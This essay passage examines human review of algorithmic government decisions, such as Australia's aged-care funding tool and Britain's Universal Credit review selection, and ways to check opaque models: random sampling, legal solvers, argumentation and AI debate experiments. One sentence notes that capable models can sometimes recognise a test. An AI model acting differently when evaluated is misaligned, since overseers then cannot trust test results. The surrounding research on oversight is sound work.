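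In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested such overrides by comparing bail judges' decisions with what would have happened under the algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average across all the judges would have hidden. Those judges seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to a single striking fact.

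London's police tested live facial recognition in trials between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed six of them, counted 42 usable matches between passers-by and a watch list. Officers thought 26 were credible, but only eight proved correct. Green cites this as a failure of human review, because the officers believed about three times as many matches as they should have. But they also rejected 16 matches. Of the 22 people they then managed to stop, eight (36%) were the right person, compared with eight in 42 (19%) if they had acted on every match. Although the officers were overconfident, their review improved on the software alone, provided that not too many of the matches they rejected were correct.

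### What has changed with current systems

Most of this research concerned warning systems, forecasts and risk scores. A language model also produces plausible reasons for its answers, including wrong answers. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to assess its output critically. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but their remaining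 mistakes are not necessarily easier to spot.

Current models do not always outperform the person checking them, however. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. They also found that both the assessment and a language model would have done worse than the judge if either had decided alone.

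Long use of AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to help find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

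Mistakes can become harder for a reviewer to catch as a program becomes more accurate. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the reviewer with 240 files a day gets about one mistake instead of 12. She has to stay alert through about 239 correct files to find it, and she gets little practice at recognising mistakes.

### Reviewers who caught faulty inputs

The best evidence that reviewers add something comes from Allegheny County, and Green acknowledges it. A technical fault fed wrong data into the county's risk score, and workers were not told that the scores they saw for some families were incorrect. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

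These workers had heard what the caller said about the child and could look up the family's history, so they could see that the model's score did not fit what they already knew, without needing to understand the model. HMRC's experienced staff similarly checked travel matches against payroll records. A payslip from a British employer is good evidence that someone still lives in Britain, whatever the airline data suggest. Both groups caught mistakes by checking the program against a separate source. A reviewer who saw only the score and the data behind it would have been much less likely to catch them.

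### Reviewers who could not disagree

The Australian government removed the power to override an algorithm's result from people who did have separate information. Older people who want publicly funded help at home see an assessor, who may spend up to three hours with someone whose needs are complex. The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which became mandatory in November 2025. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low can cost the person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision.

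*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that early guidance promised assessors an override, which the government removed before the tool went live. According to internal documents released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), the department told assessment organisations that assessors must accept the tool's result for continuing support at home. Assessors could still override the result for some other services, such as residential and end-of-life care, and the department would monitor how often they did so.

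At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, department official Julia Atkinson answered that the delegate's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. The assessor's written notes help with planning the person's care but do not affect their funding. The delegate can therefore catch a wrong answer on the form, but can do nothing when the answers are right and the algorithm handles them badly. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, and in June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority route.

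The department had a serious reason for removing discretion. Under the old system, people with similar needs could get very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors put about 20–25% of people nationally on the highest level of funding, but as many as 60% in some places. An algorithm removes that variation, but treating similar people alike does not show that they are getting the right amount.

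There is little evidence on whether the algorithm performs well enough to be used without a person making the final decision. The department told assessors that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed those data, which came from a 2023 trial, and advised running a new system for a time before letting it determine funding. Taylor Fry assumed that a person might still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the system would perform well enough without one.

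Aged care minister Sam Rae defended the process in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), saying that people do the clinical assessment, the algorithm applies the same rules to everyone, and a person signs the result. He added that only half a percent of 260,000 recent assessments had led to a request for review. As with American insurers, a low number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Requests also rose, according to Liao, from 170 in the whole of the previous financial year to 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026. The department had closed 606 of the 989. It had changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The department therefore changed 22% of the decisions in all closed requests, or 59% of those it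 either confirmed or changed, though neither figure is the tool's error rate.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, against the government's wishes, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would require the tool to "support, not replace" the assessor's judgement, iTnews reports, but later that month it had still not passed the lower house. Under the government's narrower proposal, a delegate who thought the algorithm had misjudged an unusual case could refer it to the head of the department, who would have some discretion. Rae expected this to apply to very few people, but he had not yet decided what would trigger a referral.

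The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he wanted delegates to be able to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. He said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because outside experts could examine it. The email also acknowledged that the published rules left out the equations for "compounding factors", which adjust the result for people with complicated needs. Delegates are most likely to disagree with the algorithm about these people.

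The government expects the new referral route to open in January 2027 and has ordered an independent review. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee again called in November 2026 for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. The Ombudsman had not tested whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Those examples justify giving someone the power to correct such cases, but they do not show that assessors would use a general override well. The earlier variation between regions is a reason to check whether they would.

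Australia's delegates are also an extreme example of Green's point about blame. They put their names to funding levels they have no power to change, whereas a worker in Allegheny County could at least have overridden a bad score.

### When people decide, but a model chooses the cases

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. A member of staff then examines the claim and decides whether the payment is correct. The department says staff will always make these decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

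This is a better division of work than Michigan's, where the software could record a finding of fraud with no employee involved. But the department's assurance covers only the decision to change a claimant's payment, not the earlier decision to investigate her. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group, found that 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. In the other 79%, someone has gone through an intrusive check of a correct claim. A conscientious official can close such a case quickly, but the claimant will still have spent time on it and worried about it.

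The official also sees only the claims selected for review. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and 10% of the claims in each group contain errors. The selection model sends staff 2,000 claims from the first group and 1,000 from the second, and within each group it picks no better than chance. Staff decide every case correctly and find 200 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. But people in the first group are twice as likely to be investigated, with no difference in error rates to justify it. Anyone who counted only the errors found would think the first group made twice as many, and a model trained on those counts might select even more of its members. Comparing errors per review would reveal the problem, because the rate is 10% in both groups.

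The Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. The DWP keeps some of the new model's criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot avoid them. That is a fair reason for not telling claimants exactly why the model picked them, but the department could still publish how often it selects each group and how often it finds an error. To test the model, it could also review a random sample of claims. If random selection finds errors in 20% of claims, a model that finds them in 21% adds almost nothing, but if random selection finds them in only 5%, the model saves many honest people from an investigation. The 21% figure describes the reviews in general, so it does not show how well the new model works.

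Human decision-making protects a Universal Credit claimant from losing money just because a model selected her claim, if staff review the claim with an open mind. They may not, because an official who knows that a model selected the claim may expect to find something wrong. The department could test this by mixing randomly chosen claims with the model's selections and not telling staff which are which.

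### How to test a reviewer

Allegheny County's workers and the better bail judges had information the program lacked and were free to act on it. They also needed enough time to use it. An agency can provide all three and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes, so it has to measure that.

Airports test baggage screeners by using software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefit agency could test its reviewers in the same way by planting wrong recommendations, as long as it removed the planted files before anyone acted on them. If it planted 100 and its reviewers caught 30, their true catch rate would probably be between about 20% and 40%. The agency would also have to include recommendations it knew to be right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

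Override records are easier to collect, but an override rate alone shows very little. In the table, a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. One reviewer catches 30% of the mistakes and overrides 1% of the correct decisions. Another overrides the same number of decisions at random.

| | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
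| Catches 30% of mistakes | 245 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Overrides at random | 245 | 12 | 233 | 721 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 2.45%, but the careful one reduces errors by 11% and the random one raises them by 44%. To tell them apart, an agency needs an independent expert to re-examine samples of both the cases they changed and the cases they left alone. It should also record the reasons for each override, since many overrides for the same reason may point to a fault in the program. The Australian department had not counted how many times delegates challenged the algorithm's result, so its officials could not give the Senate a figure.

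A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. As a group, these methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. They also take longer, because the reviewer has to work through the file herself.

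An agency that cannot afford to have reviewers judge every case before seeing the program's answer could do this for a random sample. Suppose reviewers disagree with the program in 8% of cases when they judge the file first, but override it in only 1% when they see its answer first. Seeing the answer first then changes their minds, or stops them from forming a view, in about 7% of cases. An expert would have to check who was right in those cases. If the program was usually right, the agency may not need someone to review every file. If the reviewers were usually right, showing them the program's answer first wastes the judgement the agency pays them for.

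## How can decisions be checked when no person can follow them?

Allegheny County's workers caught faulty risk scores because they knew what the caller had said about the child. That knowledge would help much less with a system that combines thousands of facts in ways no reviewer could reconstruct, even with a month for each file. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software were far simpler than that, but agencies can now use models that are much harder to follow and may sometimes be more accurate than any model people can understand.

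An agency that uses a model that no person can follow can test the model's results, or require a justification that people can check regardless of how the decision was made. It can let people use their own AI to challenge decisions. It can also limit how complicated the system is, or leave some decisions to officials.

### Testing results instead of reasoning

An agency can judge software by its results even when no one can follow how it reaches them. The agency draws decisions at random, has someone work out the right answer in each case without seeing the software's answer, and counts the software's mistakes. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did.

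If the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 decisions and an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if the agency checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistake, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions checked, so the agency would need about 3,000 checks without a mistake to show an error rate below 0.1%. If it finds three mistakes among the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

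Checking a random sample takes little work, because the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many decisions the software makes. At half an hour each, 300 checks take 150 hours. But a 1% error rate across a million decisions still means 10,000 wrong ones.

A random sample can also miss mistakes that all fall on one small group. Suppose the software decides 100,000 cases and gets only 200 wrong, all of them those of people who cross a land border to work. A sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of including none of them. The agency could find the fault by checking those 200 cases, but only if it had thought of cross-border workers as a group. HMRC did not foresee how its travel match would affect people in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin. Appeals are better at finding such mistakes because the people affected know something is wrong.

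The result also depends on what share of mistakes the checker notices. When she finds no mistakes in a sample of 300 decisions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.4% if she notices 70% of mistakes, and 3.3% if she notices 30%. For some decisions, nobody can tell what the right answer is when the decision is made. A lender can wait to see which borrowers repay, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

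The correct answers used to test a system should come from someone other than the people who built it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) tested programs that decide whether a South Korean company was a small or medium enterprise on a given date, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Listed companies state their status in every annual report, which gave Bae 10,901 independent answers. A program that Bae wrote from the law agreed with 83–86% of them, and with 89–90% once it included a provision that let some companies keep their old status for a time.

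Four language models also wrote programs for the test. Giving the models the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded their programs against Bae's own than against the companies' statements, although part of that difference follows from how the comparison works. A checker who reads the law the same way as the programmer can therefore overrate the program. But records can also mislead a checker, because they show what people did, which may not be what the law required. If the Australian department had tested Robodebt against debts its staff had earlier calculated by averaging, the software would have passed.

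The agency should also sample real decisions instead of running special test cases, since capable models can sometimes recognise a test.

### Justifications that people can check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Programs such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI system without knowing how the system found it. They only have to make sure the system proved the statement they wanted. Legal decisions are harder to check because lawyers don't agree about the law as completely as mathematicians agree about logic, although they come close on some points, such as income limits.

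Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built software that compares the reasons in an official letter with the law (*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, 2025). They applied it to CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, the federal food benefit for people on low incomes. A language model turns each eligibility rule into a logical formula, with a reference to its source, and does the same with the letter's reasons. A program called a solver then checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, it lists the rules that conflict.

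In one case from 2020, San Diego County moved to end a man's food benefit because his income was too high. The county counted $728.11 a month in wages from his part-time job and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance. The total, $2,678.41, was above the limit for one person, which was $2,082 even under the more generous of two tests. The solver found this reason consistent with the rule. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to an approval but left the reason as it was, the solver reported a contradiction with the income rule.

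They tested 50 cases, each in its original and reversed form, and the software classified about 98% of them correctly. It was worse at identifying the rule responsible, especially when the rule concerned income or student status. Reversing a decision creates an obvious mistake, so the test does not show how well the software would catch the subtler mistakes in real letters.

When a letter fails the check, its reason doesn't support the decision, though the decision may still be right for some other reason. A letter can also pass and be wrong, because the solver doesn't check whether the income figures are correct. If the unemployment payments had gone to someone else with the same name, the solver would not have detected the error, but the man would have noticed it immediately.

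Many decisions depend on weighing reasons instead of applying a limit. Researchers in *computational argumentation* represent such a decision as a set of arguments that support or attack one another, and use a fixed method to work out which arguments prevail. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes running appeals as an exchange of such arguments, even where nobody can see inside the system. In one example, a woman over 18 is told that she can't apply for a youth loan. She replies that she is under 25 and unemployed, which the rules may treat as an exception. The bank loses unless it can answer her argument, for instance with an identity card showing that she is 26. Dignum and colleagues have not tested the idea.

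*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) tests a related method on treatments for an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines and lists arguments for and against each treatment. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and notes which patients the argument applies to. For a particular patient, the software removes the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest with a fixed formula.

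An agency could use the same formula for hardship grants. Suppose the case for paying starts at a neutral 0.5. An applicant's rent arrears support it with strength 0.6, and her savings count against it with strength 0.8. The argument against is stronger by 0.2, so the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The agency refuses anything below 0.5, so it refuses her application. If she shows that the savings belong to her mother, that argument no longer counts and the score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

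She might instead persuade the agency that it gives savings too much weight. If it lowers their strength from 0.8 to 0.4, her score becomes 0.6, as does that of everyone else in the same position, including people who never appealed. The Australian tribunal had no way to extend its Robodebt rulings to other people like this. But a mistaken change would affect just as many people, so an agency would need to test each change before adopting it.

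Dejl and colleagues tested their method on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The best version matched answers based on an oncologist's advice 88% of the time, compared with 86% when they asked the same language model directly. Other versions did worse, and one matched only 44% of the time. The method's arithmetic is easy to check, but the strengths come from a language model, and an applicant may never learn why it gave savings a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

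### Rules that computers can read

A computer can check a decision against the law only if someone has translated the law into code. Governments usually publish just the text, and each agency or software company then writes its own code version. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a paper for the OECD, proposes that governments publish an official code version alongside the text. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) reports that New South Wales did this with a gaming regulation in 2020. If benefit rules were published this way, a claimant or her adviser could enter her details and compare the result with the agency's decision.

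Writing a law as code can also reveal mistakes. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, and found a bug in the French government's software while using the language to code the rules on family benefits.

But code has to settle on one reading of the law. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) warns that programmers can build their own interpretation into software, which leaves people no room to disagree with it. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) ran the votes of Italy's 2022 general election through three readings of the electoral law's clause that distributes seats among constituencies. Every word of the clause is clear, but it doesn't specify the order of the steps. The most direct step-by-step reading replaces four of the deputies elected under the reading that officials use. Under that step-by-step reading,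 starting from the other end of the list of constituencies changes six deputies. A solver could confirm that each result follows from the coded version of the law that produced it.

Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, would keep a rule's ordinary text authoritative and use code as an aid, mainly where the rule is precise and measurable. They mention Symbium, a company that has coded parts of California's permit rules for home solar panels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a similar view among Australian commentators, who think a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker.

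Bae found an example of such a provision in Germany, where health insurers can stop a hospital from performing certain operations if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will do enough of them. Over four years of decisions, the share of below-threshold hospital sites that insurers allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%. The hospitals' circumstances may have changed, but no program could work out from the provision's wording alone which doubts are substantial.

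### AI help for challengers and reviewers

A reviewer who cannot follow an AI system's decision might use a second AI system to find weak points in it. In *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims. In an appeal against a refusal, one system could defend the decision while the other attacked it.

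In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, who judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time. Most real advisers are right more often than this one, so the experiment exaggerates how often people would be misled. But when an agency's system is wrong, someone who hears only from that system is no better protected than the people in the experiment.

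Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. They balanced the judges so that about half held a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no clear difference. Combining several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to the more confident people, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

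AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Both are older models, and stronger ones may make better judges.

People who had read a debate were still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. That accuracy may be good enough to select cases for closer review, but not to decide an appeal. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. A tribunal with a 900-page file and an hour to read it is in much the same position as those judges, so debate might help it more than these averages suggest.

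An agency might prefer to have a panel of AI reviewers check its decisions. In panels of seven copies of one model, reviewers who were in the minority but right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority and wrong switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, correct minority reviewers gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and wrong ones switched to the correct answer 27.8% of the time. This suggests that a second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different model.

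Affected people also need help. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that people applying for American food benefits could not verify how officials had calculated the amount. Some thought a language model could find the problem and help them appeal. But it may do this badly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes an AI system that was asked whether a state can take back overpaid food benefits from someone's unemployment benefit. It cited four Alaskan provisions, including one about child support, but none gave the state that power. A lawyer would discover this by looking up the provisions, but a claimant might let the state take the money.

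Chatbots also get simpler things wrong. In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones.

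Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results through the website. Microsoft says it has improved Copilot's answers.

An appeal deadline can be harder to look up than a voting deadline, which is on official websites, because it may depend on the benefit and the date of the letter. A claimant who gets the deadline wrong can lose a case she would have won. An agency can largely prevent this by printing the deadline on the letter.

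The side that can afford a stronger model may also have an advantage. Both debate experiments gave the two sides the same model, so they don't show how a claimant with a free chatbot would do against an agency with a much stronger one.

### Keeping the system simple or slow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using only models that people can understand for important decisions. She argued in 2019 that any explanation of an incomprehensible model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched it perfectly would be just as complicated. She also thinks that a simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and income. If many different models fit the data equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

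Rudin's best-known example is a rule that predicts a defendant will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences at any age. On data from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found in 2018 that a formula using only age and previous convictions also did as well as COMPAS, which can draw on 137 pieces of information. A defendant can see at once that Rudin's rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object.

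Critics reply that simple models work less well with photographs or long documents, where single pixels and words mean little. Rudin has built more readable models for images too, but they take more work. Understanding a model doesn't always help people catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who could see how a simple model priced flats were worse at noticing its large errors than people who couldn't, apparently because they had too much to look at.

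The most serious argument for a complex model is that it may make fewer mistakes, but the number left after appeals also matters. Suppose a complex model wrongly refuses 200 people and the best simple one wrongly refuses 300. If appeals correct 20% of the complex model's mistakes and 60% of the simple one's, because people can see what to dispute, 160 wrong refusals remain under the complex model and 120 under the simple one. An agency would have to measure how often appeals correct each model's mistakes before it could choose.

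A legislature could also limit complexity directly, for example by capping the number of facts a system may use or by requiring that a clerk be able to reproduce any decision by hand within half an hour. An agency could get around the cap on facts by using a single "fact" that is the output of another complicated model. The Basel Committee's approach to bank capital is harder to evade, because it lets banks use complex models but limits how far the result can fall below that of a standard formula. Similarly, a benefit agency could let its software refuse someone automatically only if that person was also ineligible under a simple published rule.

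Delays give people time to act even if they never understand the system. Trading halts and notice periods both work this way. On 30 June, San Diego County wrote to the man with two incomes that his food benefit would end on 31 July. On 6 July he asked for a hearing, and he kept the benefit while he waited for the result. Delay is less useful when the system has refused someone a new benefit, because she has to go without it while she waits.

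An expiry date makes an agency justify a system or rule again after a few years. Chaudhri and colleagues explain that this may be necessary because rules pile up when legislators rarely go back to them and agencies get more blame for allowing something harmful than for forbidding something useful. But legislators can renew an expiring law without reading it, and an expiry date can also make a law harder to interpret. The provision that Bae had to include in the Korean program expired on 31 March 2018, and its wording left unclear whether companies could then claim a further three years' grace. The companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different answers.

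### Decisions reserved for people

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), the American law professor Frank Pasquale accepts that automation can be efficient where both the law and the facts are clear. But he argues that due process and appeals depend on one person explaining a decision to another, which he thinks software cannot reproduce, so a responsible person must put the reasons into words. His later book, *New Laws of Robotics*, extends the idea to other professions, and its first law is that AI should complement professionals and not replace them, according to *Humanizing Automation* in Issues in Science and Technology.

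An official who has to give the reasons for a decision can be questioned about them, and can change her mind when she hears something new. The rule also discourages agencies from adopting a system that nobody can defend in public. But if the official gets a recommendation she cannot understand and a model drafts her letter, she may be signing reasons she would not have reached herself. To get what Pasquale wants, the agency would have to let her decide without the recommendation, and would lose whatever accuracy it offered.

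Reserving these decisions for officials could be expensive. Suppose an agency ends 50,000 benefits a year and an official needs an hour for each decision. If each official works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs about 31 of them. If they are wrong in 6% of cases and the software would have been wrong in 3%, using officials also adds 1,500 mistakes a year.

Work reserved for people may not get done if there are too few staff. A right to speak to an official, for example, is of little use to someone who can't get through on the phone. Call-centre staff who deal with SNAP eligibility must be public employees with access to live case files. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes high turnover and chronic understaffing in these jobs, and cites a court's finding that Missouri's call centre and application process were overwhelmed.

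An agency can let software approve claims but not refuse them, as Medicare's WISeR programme does by requiring a clinician for every refusal. It could also automate the income limits and have people apply the provisions that call for judgement, such as the German one about substantial doubts.

### The five responses in one benefit case

The man in San Diego said at his hearing that his unemployment insurance might end that month. California's rules count the income a household can reasonably anticipate, so a case like his can depend on a forecast. Suppose software that nobody could follow had predicted that the payments would continue, when they were about to stop. His income would have fallen to $728 a month, well below the limit, and ending his food benefit would have been a mistake.

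| Response | What it could do in his case | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Testing results | Later records would show that the forecast was wrong, but a sample of 300 from 100,000 cases has a 0.3% chance of including his | The average claimant |
| A justification people can check | The letter would say that the county expects $1,950.30 a month to continue, and he could send proof of his last payment | Him, if someone has to consider the proof |
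| AI help | It could tell him which document to send and by when | Him, if the advice is correct |
| A simpler or slower system | A simple model that assumed last month's income would continue would make the same mistake, but he could see why. A delay would let him keep the benefit while he sent the document | The average claimant, if the simple model is accurate enough, and him, if he can appeal or has time to respond |
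| A reserved decision | An official could ask him when the payments end | Him, if she has time to ask |

Testing a sample of results would do almost nothing for him, but it is the only one of these checks that could help people who never complain. If the forecasts often went wrong because the software had no record of when payments end, the test would probably reveal it, and the agency could correct the fault for everyone. A checkable justification would help him most, because he has a document proving a fact that is missing from the software's data.

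Neither would help much if the forecast had been about whether Target would give him more hours. No document could settle that, and an official would also be guessing. The county could avoid relying on the guess by paying him now and adjusting the amount once it knew what he had earned. He might then have to repay some of the money. The real claimant accepted that risk when he kept his food benefit during his appeal, which he lost.
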